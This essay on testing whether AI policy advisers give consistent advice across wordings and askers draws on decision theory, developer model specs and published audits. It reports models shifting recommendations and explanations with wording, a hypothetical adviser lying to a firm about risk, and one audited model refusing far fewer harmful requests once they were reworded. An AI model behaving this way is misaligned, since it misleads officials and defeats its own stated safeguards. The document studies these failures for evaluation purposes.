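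An evaluator could vary the safety test case in three ways. Changing the ministry's name should not affect the advice, but making the test worse at catching dangerous models should weaken support for requiring it. If the evaluator moves the likely victims of an accident abroad, the right response depends on whether a government should give foreigners' safety the same weight as its own citizens', which people disagree about. Unless the asker has settled that question, the evaluator can report how much the advice changed but has no basis for marking the change right or wrong.

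## Whether every change can be excused

When an adviser gives two aides opposite answers, its defender can always find some difference between their questions. Perhaps one aide wrote "test" and the other "block", or one asked in the morning and the other after lunch. If any such difference can count as a difference between decision problems, no change in advice is ever spurious. In the notation used earlier, the defender can make the exact wording part of the decision problem d. Q(d) then contains only one question, so the adviser satisfies description invariance trivially.

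Sensible people seem to violate many principles of decision theory, and the easiest way to defend a principle is to redescribe the outcomes until the violation disappears. Decision theorists have worried about this defence for more than fifty years. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that without limits on redescription, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

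### Maurice and the mountains

The philosophers' standard example is a traveller called Maurice. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, offers him three pairs of options:

| Options | Maurice's choice | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Home or Rome** | home | cities bore him |
| **Rome or mountaineering** | Rome | mountaineering frightens him |
| **Mountaineering or home** | mountaineering | staying at home would be cowardly |

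Maurice seems to violate transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains, but he doesn't prefer home to the mountains. Yet his reasons make sense. He thinks it is cultured to turn down the mountains for Rome, but cowardly to turn them down for an evening at home.

The circle vanishes if "staying at home" is really two outcomes. Maurice then has a consistent ranking:

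home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home as a coward.

Unfortunately, the same trick works for everyone. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Splitting "Fiat" in two gives Herb a consistent ranking as well. In general, any circle of A over B, B over C and C over A becomes

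A when the alternative is B > B > C > A when the alternative is C.

Someone defending an adviser could likewise treat "requiring the test when the aide says 'test'" and "requiring the test when the aide says 'block'" as two different policies.

Redescribing Maurice's outcomes doesn't protect him from a money pump. A trader could still charge him for each swap, from the mountains to Rome, from Rome to home, and from home back to the mountains. Broome considers this unfair, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the trader's own last offer makes staying at home cowardly. Filipović replies that the trader uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks, so a principle meant to protect people from exploitation ought to protect him here.

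Some such splits should be allowed. The economist Amartya Sen imagined someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the extra option, much as a listener can learn something about the facts from a speaker's wording. Tea with this host is no longer the same prospect, so the guest's change of mind is legitimate.

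### Differences that justify a preference

Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really is cowardly for Maurice when he has just refused a mountain trip, it is worse than an ordinary evening in, so he may treat the two as different outcomes. Another version, which has the same effect, lets people distinguish outcomes however they like but requires them to be indifferent between those outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference.

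The proposal rules out the silliest excuses for a changed recommendation. For example, nobody has reason to prefer a safety test because an aide asked about it before lunch. But people can have reason to care whether a test takes one month or six, so a difference in length could excuse a change.

But Broome's criterion also brings value judgements into a test that theorists wanted to keep purely formal. Many of them are moderate Humeans, who hold that a set of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but that no single preference can be irrational on its own. To apply the criterion, someone has to decide whether refusing the mountains is cowardly and whether cowardice matters. Broome accepts this, and concludes that moderate Humeans must either abandon their view or allow people any pattern of choices.

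Filipović shows that these judgements quickly become difficult. Suppose Maurice doesn't mind looking like a coward, but knows he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to visit some. If feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat shouldn't count too. To answer, we apparently have to decide first whether Maurice's preference is reasonable, which is what we were trying to find out. Grüne-Yanoff raises a similar objection. Invariance should help to explain what rationality requires, but Broome's criterion already relies on a notion of rationality.

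This circularity is a serious problem for a general theory of rationality, but a smaller one for evaluating advice. An evaluator can state the asker's aims beforehand and check whether a difference affects them. Herb wants only a high return, and whether Volkswagen is on his list doesn't affect what Fiat shares will earn. If his feelings about the pairing also matter to him, return isn't his only aim, and his adviser needs to know that. This method helps less when the aims are vague. A ministry that says it wants "safety" may not have decided how much accidents abroad should count.

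### The chooser's own reasons

The philosopher James Dreier thinks that a difference should count only if it matters to the person choosing. Baccelli and Mongin explain the point with another of Sen's examples. A guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smallest when the largest is unavailable. A polite rule against taking the largest available slice explains both choices. But a guest who grabbed a slice without thinking might have chosen the same way, and that explanation would then be false.

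Dreier would therefore ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, since staying at home becomes cowardly once mountaineering is an option, but he can imagine it. If he says yes, his preferences are consistent. If he had never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or doesn't care what he is turning down, they are irrational.

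The test is too permissive, because Herb can pass it by reporting suitable imaginary preferences. It can also fail people who seem reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, invents Mauricette, who chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because in Italy she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed. She would answer no to Maurice's question. The right question for her is about Rome without homesickness, so the questioner must already know which outcome to split, or else ask about all of them.

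In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, Pettit (1991) treats two outcomes as different if they differ in a property that people want or want to avoid. In Mamou's illustration, going to the cinema is attractive to John as an evening out and unattractive because it would disappoint his mother. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much to Dreier's view, since the properties people care about are their reasons for their preferences. Pettit's approach does suit advice, though, because an aide can probably list the properties that matter in a safety test, such as its cost and how many dangerous models it misses, more easily than she can rank imaginary outcomes. The list would still need to exclude properties like "offered alongside Volkswagen", or Herb would again count as rational.

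Mamou thinks that decision theory shouldn't try to settle which description is right. It assumes that the description already includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may say this of either the list with three outcomes or the list with four, but not both, so he can't switch lists when someone notices the circle. This requirement is useful, but Filipović points out that it doesn't stop Herb, because he can commit himself to his peculiar list from the beginning.

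An evaluator can look for a good reason for the change or for the model's actual reason, depending on what they want to know. If a change in the facts justifies the new recommendation, the official has received good advice even if the model was responding to something else. But a model that was responding to something else gives the evaluator little reason to expect good advice next time.

### Applying an excuse everywhere

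Moral philosophers have a related principle, universalizability, which R. M. Hare defended in the 1950s and 1960s. Anyone who judges two cases differently must be able to point to a relevant difference between them, and "this one is about me" is not enough. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines that A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a place where creditors can have debtors jailed. If B thinks he ought to jail A for not paying, he has to accept that C ought to jail him, unless the cases differ in a relevant way.

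Universalizability alone doesn't determine which differences are relevant. B, who has red hair, might propose that creditors should spare red-haired debtors. Hare allows principles to be as specific as anyone likes, but B would have to accept this one in imaginary cases too, and few people would accept it in a case where they were a debtor with brown hair.

An evaluator can demand the same of an adviser. If the adviser opposes "blocking" releases because it would delay useful products, it should count the same delay against "testing". If it supports a rule when advising one regulator because regulators are responsible for the public, it should give that reason the same weight when advising another.

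Defenders of decision theory don't always meet this demand. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a puzzle by the French economist Allais, in which someone makes two choices before a ball is drawn from an urn of 100. The prizes are in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice: safe option** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **First choice: gamble** | 500 | 0 | 100 |
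| **Second choice: smaller prize** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Second choice: larger prize** | 500 | 0 | 0 |

In both choices, the options differ only on the first eleven balls, and in the same way. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, therefore permits taking the safe option and then the smaller prize, or the gamble and then the larger prize. Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option first and then go for the larger prize.

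To reconcile this with the theory, some philosophers say that ball 11 brings a worse outcome in the first gamble, because the person regrets having turned down a certain fortune. But then regret should also count for balls 1 to 10, where someone who took the safe option has missed out on 500 million. Once every outcome includes its regret, whether the excuse works depends on which regrets are larger.

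Baccelli and Mongin also object that such redescriptions usually save a principle only by making it inapplicable. They want the principle, together with the new description, to imply the puzzling choice. That is probably too much to ask of an adviser, since several options may be acceptable, but it seems right to ask how the new description supports the choice. If the adviser explains that "block" suggested a harsher bill, its two answers become compatible, but the adviser still has to explain why a harsher bill would be worse.

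### Letting the decision maker judge

None of this settles who decides which differences are relevant. Filipović argues that if the chooser decides, almost any difference will count as relevant, but if someone else decides, that person needs a theory of what is worth caring about. Sen suggested grouping options that are alike in relevant information, but Grüne-Yanoff notes that it is hard to give clear criteria for this.

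Kahneman and Tversky eventually let people compare both versions of a problem and decide for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. Under this standard, which Kahneman called lenient invariance, people who choose differently are incoherent only if they conclude that the differences don't justify it. This avoids the need for what he called a "judgment from on high" about which versions are equivalent.

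Kahneman expected people to condemn their own inconsistency. In 1984 he and Tversky wrote that respondents confronted with their conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that the two never published figures to support this. In the psychologist Deborah Frisch's 1993 experiments, mentioned earlier, about a third to a half of the people who changed their answer between versions of the disease problem didn't consider this an error.

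People may violate a principle of rationality because they don't understand it. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky suggested that if a principle is truly rational, people should accept it more readily as they understand it better. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by describing ground beef to each participant first as "85% lean" or "15% fat" and then the other way. Asked how lean or fatty the beef was compared with other beef, 45% of participants rated it differently under the two descriptions. The experimenters then showed both descriptions side by side and invited participants to revise their ratings. Only 15% of all participants did, so at least two thirds of those who had been inconsistent kept their ratings.

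The participants also rated how reasonable it was to treat the two descriptions differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average rating was 6.4 among those who had done so and 3.3 among the others. Everyone then read an argument for invariance and an argument that wording conveys information. Only 2% changed their ratings of the beef, and the average reasonableness rating rose from 4.7 to 5.4, a small move away from invariance. The arguments had no significant effect in the experiment about a doctor's wording and almost none in the one about the disease problem.

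This is weaker evidence against invariance than it looks. Someone who accepts that wording conveys information can still think that descriptions conveying the same information deserve the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that their results may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and for the disease problem they report results only for the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question. They acknowledge that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results in 2022 with another method. Many people in that study said they wanted to follow standard axioms of choice, and then revised lottery choices that had violated them.

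Lenient invariance does rule out some switches in practice, since many people admit that their own switches were errors. But it treats identical switches differently, because a switch counts as an error if the participant regrets it but not if they defend it, however poorly. People who have just given two different answers may also want to think the difference was reasonable, which could partly explain the gap between 6.4 and 3.3. Equally, people who already thought a difference was reasonable may have been more willing to give different answers.

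### When the adviser is an AI model

The person asking for advice is the decision maker, so the natural way to apply lenient invariance is to show an official both questions and ask whether they call for different answers. If the official meant the same bill by "test" and "block", that largely settles the matter. But an official can wrongly call the two versions equivalent by overlooking a difference that matters to their own aims. For example, the "block" version might set no deadline for the outside body, so a harmless product could wait indefinitely.

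Asking the model is easier but much less reliable. It may answer yes to "Aren't these really the same question?" because the evaluator seems to think so, and it may supply a difference when asked "Why do these need different answers?" because the question presupposes one. Its answer about the two frames would then depend on how the evaluator framed this third question. A fluent model can also almost always produce another difference, since "block" could suggest a longer delay, a stricter regulator or a permanent ban.

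The reasons a model gave at the time aren't a reliable guide either. When Zhang and colleagues switched from gain to loss wording, the models' explanations changed along with their recommendations and made the same odds sound riskier. An evaluator who read only the explanations might conclude that the models had considered two different risks.

The model's verdicts can still be useful if the evaluator checks them. The evaluator can include pairs whose status is clear, such as two questions that differ only in the ministry's name, and two where the delay is a week in one and a year in the other. If the model calls every pair equivalent, or finds an important difference in every pair, its opinion of "test" and "block" is uninformative. The evaluator can also state the missing fact, as with the late safety reports. If the model says that "block" suggested a longer delay, the evaluator can specify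 the same delay in both questions and ask them again in separate conversations. If the recommendations still differ, the delay doesn't fully explain the change, although the model may well give another reason.

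## Which invariance standard an evaluator can defend

A model can nearly always give another reason for changing its answer, so an evaluator has to decide what must stay the same before reading the answers. An invariance standard specifies how the question may change and which part of the adviser's answer must not change with it. At least six standards have some appeal, and four cases show how they differ.

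In the reworded-odds case, two aides ask the adviser whether to require a safety test. One writes that the test catches exactly 60 of every 100 dangerous AI models, the other that it misses exactly 40, and both mention that a coin toss decided the wording. The figures clearly favour the test, but the adviser recommends it only to the aide who wrote "catches", which is a spurious change.

In the telling-words case, an official asks whether to fine labs that report late. The adviser supports fines when the official writes "20 of 50 did not report on time" and opposes them when the official writes "30 of 50 reported on time". The change is legitimate because officials tend to use the first wording when compliance has got worse, so the wording is evidence about compliance.

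The role case is also legitimate. The adviser tells a regulator to require the safety test and a self-interested firm not to take it alone, but gives both the same estimate of the risk.

In the last case, an official's values do not rank the thorough test against the fast, light one, so neither recommendation is wrong. The adviser recommends the thorough test in reply to one wording and the light test in reply to another, although the wording reveals nothing relevant.

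### Six candidate standards

Let r(q) be the recommendation in reply to question q, p(q) the adviser's estimate of how likely some event is, and A(q) the set of options the adviser treats as acceptable. The candidates are:

1. Same recommendation always: r(q) = r(q′) whenever q and q′ concern the same policy.
2. Same recommendation under informational equivalence: r(q) = r(q′) whenever the askers have the same options and aims and the difference in wording tells the adviser nothing relevant.
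3. Same facts and probabilities whoever asks: p(q) = p(q′) whenever the event, the action and the evidence are the same.
4. Same permissible set: A(q) = A(q′) whenever the decision problem and the information are the same, and each recommendation comes from that set.
5. No change without a stated difference: if r(q) ≠ r(q′), the adviser can name a difference between the questions that would justify the change.
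6. Agreement with a declared policy: the adviser states in advance which conditions call for which recommendation, and r(q) follows that policy.

The table shows whether the changed recommendation in each case violates each standard.

| Standard | Reworded odds | Telling words | Regulator and firm | Two acceptable options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdict** | violation | allowed | allowed | allowed |
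| **Same recommendation always** | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| **Same recommendation under informational equivalence** | violation | allowed | allowed | violation |
| **Same facts and probabilities** | allowed if the estimates match | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Same permissible set** | violation | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **No change without a stated difference** | violation, unless the evaluator accepts an excuse | allowed | allowed | violation |
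| **Declared policy** | violation, unless the policy mentions wording | depends on the policy | depends on the policy | depends on the policy |

A standard that always requires the same recommendation gives the wrong verdict in three of the four cases. It is the easiest standard to apply, though, because the evaluator never has to judge whether two questions are equivalent.

Requiring invariance only across informationally equivalent questions corrects two of those verdicts, but it still counts a switch between two acceptable tests as an error. An evaluator might want to forbid such switches anyway, so that a lobbyist can't choose the policy by choosing the wording. The adviser could comply by always picking, say, the acceptable option that comes first alphabetically, which would make the advice more predictable but no more correct.

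A fixed permissible set gives the right verdict in all four cases, but it is hard to find out what the set contains. The evaluator usually has to rely on the adviser's own ratings of which options are acceptable, and an adviser that rates every option acceptable can switch among them without violating the standard. The evaluator therefore also needs cases in which one option is clearly better.

This standard would also miss the earlier lie to the firm about the risk, because the firm should decline to test alone either way. Only requiring the adviser to give the same probabilities would expose the lie. That requirement is not enough by itself, because an adviser could say under both wordings that the test catches 60 in 100 and still recommend it under only one.

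Asking for a stated difference is intuitive, since people ask each other for reasons all the time. But the standard depends on who decides whether the difference would justify the change, and without a limit on acceptable excuses, any change could pass.

Declaring a policy in advance limits how an adviser can excuse its answers later. Using the earlier cost figures, an adviser might declare, "Require the test if it cuts the chance of an incident by more than 0.4 percentage points." It must then recommend the test when the cut is 0.5 points and oppose it when the cut is 0.3. A declared policy is the only one of the six standards that can reveal a missed change, because it can require the advice to change. The other five only restrict changes, so an adviser that always gives the same answer can satisfy them all.

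This standard is only as good as the policy the adviser declares, though. Suppose an adviser says it favours fines whenever more than 15 of 50 labs are late. If it then opposes fines after reading that 30 of 50 reported on time, it has broken its policy, even though the wording gave it some reason to think compliance was improving. If it had instead said it favours fines whenever compliance has probably got worse, the same answer would have been consistent. Almost any answer would be consistent with a policy of "weighing costs and benefits".

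An evaluator can defend three standards together. The adviser's estimates should stay the same for the same event, action and evidence. Its recommendations should come from one set of acceptable options when the decision problem and the information are the same. If a declared policy makes the recommendation depend on a fact, the recommendation should change when that fact crosses the stated threshold. An evaluator can check all three standards without knowing what a rejected policy would have done.

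### How a role may affect advice

The rule about estimates is easier to apply as a claim about causes. An adviser should reach a recommendation in two steps:

estimate = g(event, action, evidence)

recommendation = f(estimates, options, aims)

The asker's role appears in neither formula. It can affect an estimate only as part of the evidence. Apart from that, it affects the recommendation only through the asker's aims and the options their powers and duties leave them.

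An evaluator can test invariance with a prompt that spells out the options, aims and evidence. If the evaluator then changes only "regulator" to "developer", or the reverse, the answer should stay the same.

For example, suppose an association of developers can bind all its members and has agreed to count losses to the public in full. It faces the same choice as the regulator, so the adviser should recommend the rule to both, given the earlier cost figures. An adviser that recommends against the rule to the association because developers dislike testing is responding to the label "developer".

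The test is fair only if the asker's role adds no relevant information to the prompt. If the prompt omits the asker's aims, the adviser has to guess them, and the role is a sensible clue. A firm's eagerness to avoid testing can also be evidence about its own AI model, so the question should be about another company's model.

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) measured the effect of such a swap on salary predictions. They took 495 pairs of jobs from US government records, each with one AI-related job and one other job in the same occupation, state and industry. They asked 11 models to predict the annual salary for each set of job details under each of the two titles. Switching to the AI-related title, with every other detail unchanged, raised the predicted salary by 10.2% on average.

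Part of that increase was justified, because the AI-related jobs did pay 2.7% more than the jobs they were paired with. The models' response was 7.3% larger than this difference justified. An evaluator could treat roles the same way. If developers who ask about avoiding tests do have somewhat riskier models, the role justifies part of a shift in the estimate, and only the excess is spurious.

But it can be difficult to decide how much is excess. Trabelsi and colleagues also matched the jobs on their official wage level but did not tell the models the level. If AI-related jobs are usually at higher levels, a model would be right to raise its estimate by more than 2.7%. As with the late reports, the evaluator had information that the model had to infer.

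### The standards developers already use

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, contains a rule close to the demand for the same facts. Under the October 2025 version, the factual parts of a response to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". If users add an opinion, the model may acknowledge it but should not change its stance solely to agree. For subjective questions, the model can explain its interpretation and assumptions and should give a thoughtful rationale.

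This division suits policy advice well. The chance that a safety test misses a dangerous model is factual, while the recommendation also depends on what the asker wants. But if "factual" includes every estimate, the rule is slightly too strict. An adviser that becomes more pessimistic about compliance after reading "20 of 50 did not" would break the rule, even if officials' habits justified the inference. The rule is part of a passage on sycophancy, so OpenAI probably had users' opinions in mind rather than information leakage.

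OpenAI covers one-sided selection of facts in a separate rule on honesty, which tells models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. By default, then, a model should tell a firm about important test results even if the firm would rather ignore them.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can explicitly override both rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. An official's chatbot could therefore behave differently from the same model without such instructions, so an evaluator should test the product that officials use.

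OpenAI has revised the document several times since October 2025. *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the phrasing rule. The August update did clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

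Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. This fits the two-step picture, in which knowing more about an asker can change the model's view of their aims. The same memories should not change the estimated risk of an AI model that the asker has nothing to do with.

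OpenAI also tests its models against the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance. An AI grader scores each response from 1 to 7, and only a median score of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking these totals too seriously, since the totals don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

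This tests the model against a policy declared by the developer rather than by the model. It is poorly suited to the phrasing rule because the grader sees one conversation at a time and cannot tell whether the model would have given different facts if the user had phrased the question differently. Testing that rule requires pairs of conversations that differ only in how the user phrases the question.

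Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs for a different purpose. Each of its 1,350 pairs of requests approaches a contested topic from opposing political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader checks whether the two responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

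None of the six standards requires this, because the two answers in a pair should often disagree. A persuasive essay for the safety test and one against it should reach opposite conclusions. Equal quality matters when a regulator and a developer each ask for the best case for their side, and it matters for the labour unions whose arguments AI models tend to neglect. But two equally thorough essays could give different figures for the same risk, so an evaluator would have to compare the facts separately.

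*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) is the audit that comes closest to testing models against their own policies. Mittal asked four models what they do by default with 45 categories of potentially harmful request, what exceptions they make, and whether a fictional or professional setting matters. An AI judge then classified each stated policy as an absolute refusal, a refusal with conditions, a policy that also depends on framing, or too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations and checked whether they followed their stated policies.

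| Model | Policies too vague to test | Consistency with the testable policies |
|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 13 of 45 | 0.80 |
| **GPT-4.1** | none | 0.55 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | none | 0.29 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | none | 0.25 |

The score leaves out vague policies, which greatly helps o4-mini. If each vague policy counted as zero, o4-mini's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.57, almost the same as GPT-4.1's. Zero may be too harsh, since refusing to describe a policy is not the same as breaking one. But dropping vague policies gives advisers a reason to be vague.

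In the audit, DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse every request in 34 of the 45 categories. On one set of clearly harmful requests, it refused 66% of the originals but only 14% of the reworded versions. Under a policy of refusing without exception, the change in wording can't justify that difference.

The exact figures are less secure. Mittal's software looked for 48 refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal worded differently as compliance. DeepSeek-V3.1 was both the judge and one of the four models tested. All four are old by late-2026 standards, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT two months before the audit appeared. The method could still work for advice if the evaluator first asked for the conditional policy in several wordings, since the stated policy may vary with the asker.

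### A worked score

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 pairs of questions that are meant to be equivalent. The adviser's recommendation changes in 30 of them. Judges who have not seen the answers reject 10 of the pairs as not equivalent, and 8 of those are among the 30 that changed. This leaves 22 changes in 90 pairs.

In 9 of the 22 changes, both answers called both options acceptable, so the adviser only chose differently between them. That doesn't explain the other 13, which leaves a rate of 13 in 90, or 14%. When the evaluator repeats identical prompts and applies the same rules, the rate is 6%. Rewording therefore adds about 8 percentage points to the rate expected from noise.

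The evaluator must treat the repeated prompts and the pairs the same way. If the 6% included harmless switches between acceptable options, it should be compared with 22 in 90, or 24%.

The evaluator also writes 50 pairs whose differences should change the recommendation. The adviser gives the same recommendation within 20 of these pairs, so it misses 40% of the changes it should make.

The judges have brought the rate for the equivalent pairs down from 30% to 14%, and different judges would produce another figure. Judges can be stricter about which pairs are equivalent, or about when both options count as acceptable, and these have opposite effects. Suppose one panel rejects 25 pairs instead of 10. Another keeps the original 90, but excuses a switch only if both answers explain what would make each option the better choice. The results might be:

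| | Original judges | Stricter about equivalence | Stricter about acceptable options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs kept** | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| **Changes in those pairs** | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| **Changes excused** | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| **Changes left** | 13 (14%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (20%) |
| **Rate for repeated prompts** | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| **Added by rewording** | 8 points | 3 points | 12 points |

The rate for repeated prompts doesn't depend on whether different wordings are equivalent, but it rises when the judges excuse fewer switches. An evaluator who reported only "14%" would hide that reasonable judges could have arrived at 9% or 20%.

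The rate of missed changes can also rise or fall. Judges who demand a clearer reason for a new answer might keep only 35 of the 50 pairs. If 9 of the 20 failures are among them, the rate falls from 40% to 26%. Judges might instead keep all 50 pairs but require each change to go in the predicted direction. If 4 of the 30 changes went the wrong way, the failures rise to 24 of 50, or 48%.

Chance adds more uncertainty. With 13 changes in 90 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, which is still above the 6% for repeated prompts. With 7 in 75, the range is about 5% to 18%, so the apparent effect of rewording might be just noise. The range for the missed changes is 28% to 54%. A hundred pairs are enough to identify a very unstable adviser but not to rank two fairly good ones.

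An evaluator can reasonably combine the results into one score by subtracting the rate of unexcused changes on equivalent pairs from the rate of changes on pairs that should differ. Here that is 60% minus 14%, or 46 points. A perfect adviser would score 100. An adviser that never changes its answer would score zero, as would one that tossed a coin each time, if the judges excused none of its switches. The evaluator should also publish both rates, because officials may care more about one failure than the other.

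### Invented reasons and divided judges

Models' stated reasons are unreliable, which is a problem for any standard that relies on them, including the rule that excuses switches when the adviser calls both options acceptable.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied AI judges that checked whether two human-resources applications had followed their instructions. When the judges repeated the task, more than 99% of their verdicts stayed the same, but their justifications varied much more. For instructions that involved counting words, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of the runs. For instructions about style and tone, the figure ranged from 35% to 83%.

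A judge may give different reasons for the same verdict without inventing them. The study treated "155 words" and "156 words" as different justifications, though both support the verdict that a text is within a 200-word limit. The judge miscounted at least once, but it may have used its count each time. Still, an evaluator can infer very little from a stable verdict about whether the explanation is reliable.

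A better check is whether the reason predicts the adviser's next answer. If an adviser says it opposed a proposal because the word "block" suggested a delay, it should also oppose a "test" that explicitly causes the same delay.

Disagreement among the judges is harder to remove. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their ratings of even-handedness, and Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%. Human raters agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. These rates are less impressive than they look, because raters will often agree by chance when most cases get the same rating. Two graders who each rated a random 90% of pairs as even-handed would agree 82% of the time.

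Higher agreement between models doesn't make them better judges. Similar training data may lead them to miss the same differences. For pairs about AI policy, an official who would act on the advice may notice that "clearance" has a legal meaning that "test" lacks, even when two AI graders both rate the words as interchangeable.

The evaluator can reduce the damage by having the judges decide which pairs to accept before anyone collects the answers. In the worked score, the adviser changed its recommendation on 8 of the 10 rejected pairs and 22 of the 90 accepted pairs. If the judges had not seen the answers, this suggests that the adviser responded to real differences. If they had, they might have rejected those 8 pairs because the recommendation changed, thereby excusing the adviser's errors. The evaluator can put pairs on which the judges disagree into a separate category with its own rate.

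### An adviser that is consistently wrong

A stable bias can survive all of these precautions. Trabelsi and colleagues asked models 20 questions, each in five wordings, about what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. For study and start-up questions, it appeared in nearly every list, so the wording can hardly have mattered, and a test of description invariance would detect little wrong with those answers.

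Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. Their evidence on university programmes is stronger, because official records supply the right answers. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes and neighbouring computing programmes had awarded in a given year. The models overestimated the figures for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for the other programmes, even though the evaluators had matched the programmes on size, region and the previous year's numbers. All 11 models erred in the same direction, so comparing one model with another would not have revealed the bias.

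A model with such a bias might also overrate the benefits of releasing an AI product quickly. The experiments don't test this, but an evaluator could, by asking the model whether to require an outside safety test for a new AI model and for a new medical device, with the same costs, delays and chances of an accident. If the model recommends the test only for the medical device, it should be able to name a relevant difference that the figures leave out. This comparison could reveal a preference for one product over the other, but not a bias against testing in general, because a model with that bias would give the same wrong answer to both questions.

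The relation between consistency and accuracy is clearest for forecasts. Suppose an adviser puts the chance that safety tests will cause long delays at 20% under one wording and 60% under an equivalent one. Score each forecast by its squared error, where the outcome is 1 if the delays happen and 0 if they don't. For any two forecasts of the same event,

average squared error = (average forecast − outcome)² + (half the gap between the forecasts)².

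If there are no long delays, the two errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. An adviser that had said 40% both times would have scored 0.16. The inconsistency therefore adds 0.04 to the average error, and it would add the same amount if the delays did happen. Without long delays, an adviser that said 90% both times would be consistent but score 0.81, about four times the inconsistent adviser's error.

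Inconsistent forecasts must therefore contain some error, though a consistent forecaster can still be wrong by any amount. This also means consistent forecasters should tend to score slightly better for purely arithmetic reasons. To find out whether they also understand the subject better, an evaluator would have to average each model's forecasts across the wordings and compare the averages with what happened.

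Some of the forecasts behind policy advice can be compared with outcomes, even though the advice itself cannot. A year after a safety-test rule takes effect, everyone can see how long the tests took and how many AI models failed them. An evaluator can ask an adviser to predict these results beforehand, varying the wording of the question and the role of the asker. If the average prediction is badly wrong, recommendations based on it deserve little trust, even if they stay the same across wordings and roles.
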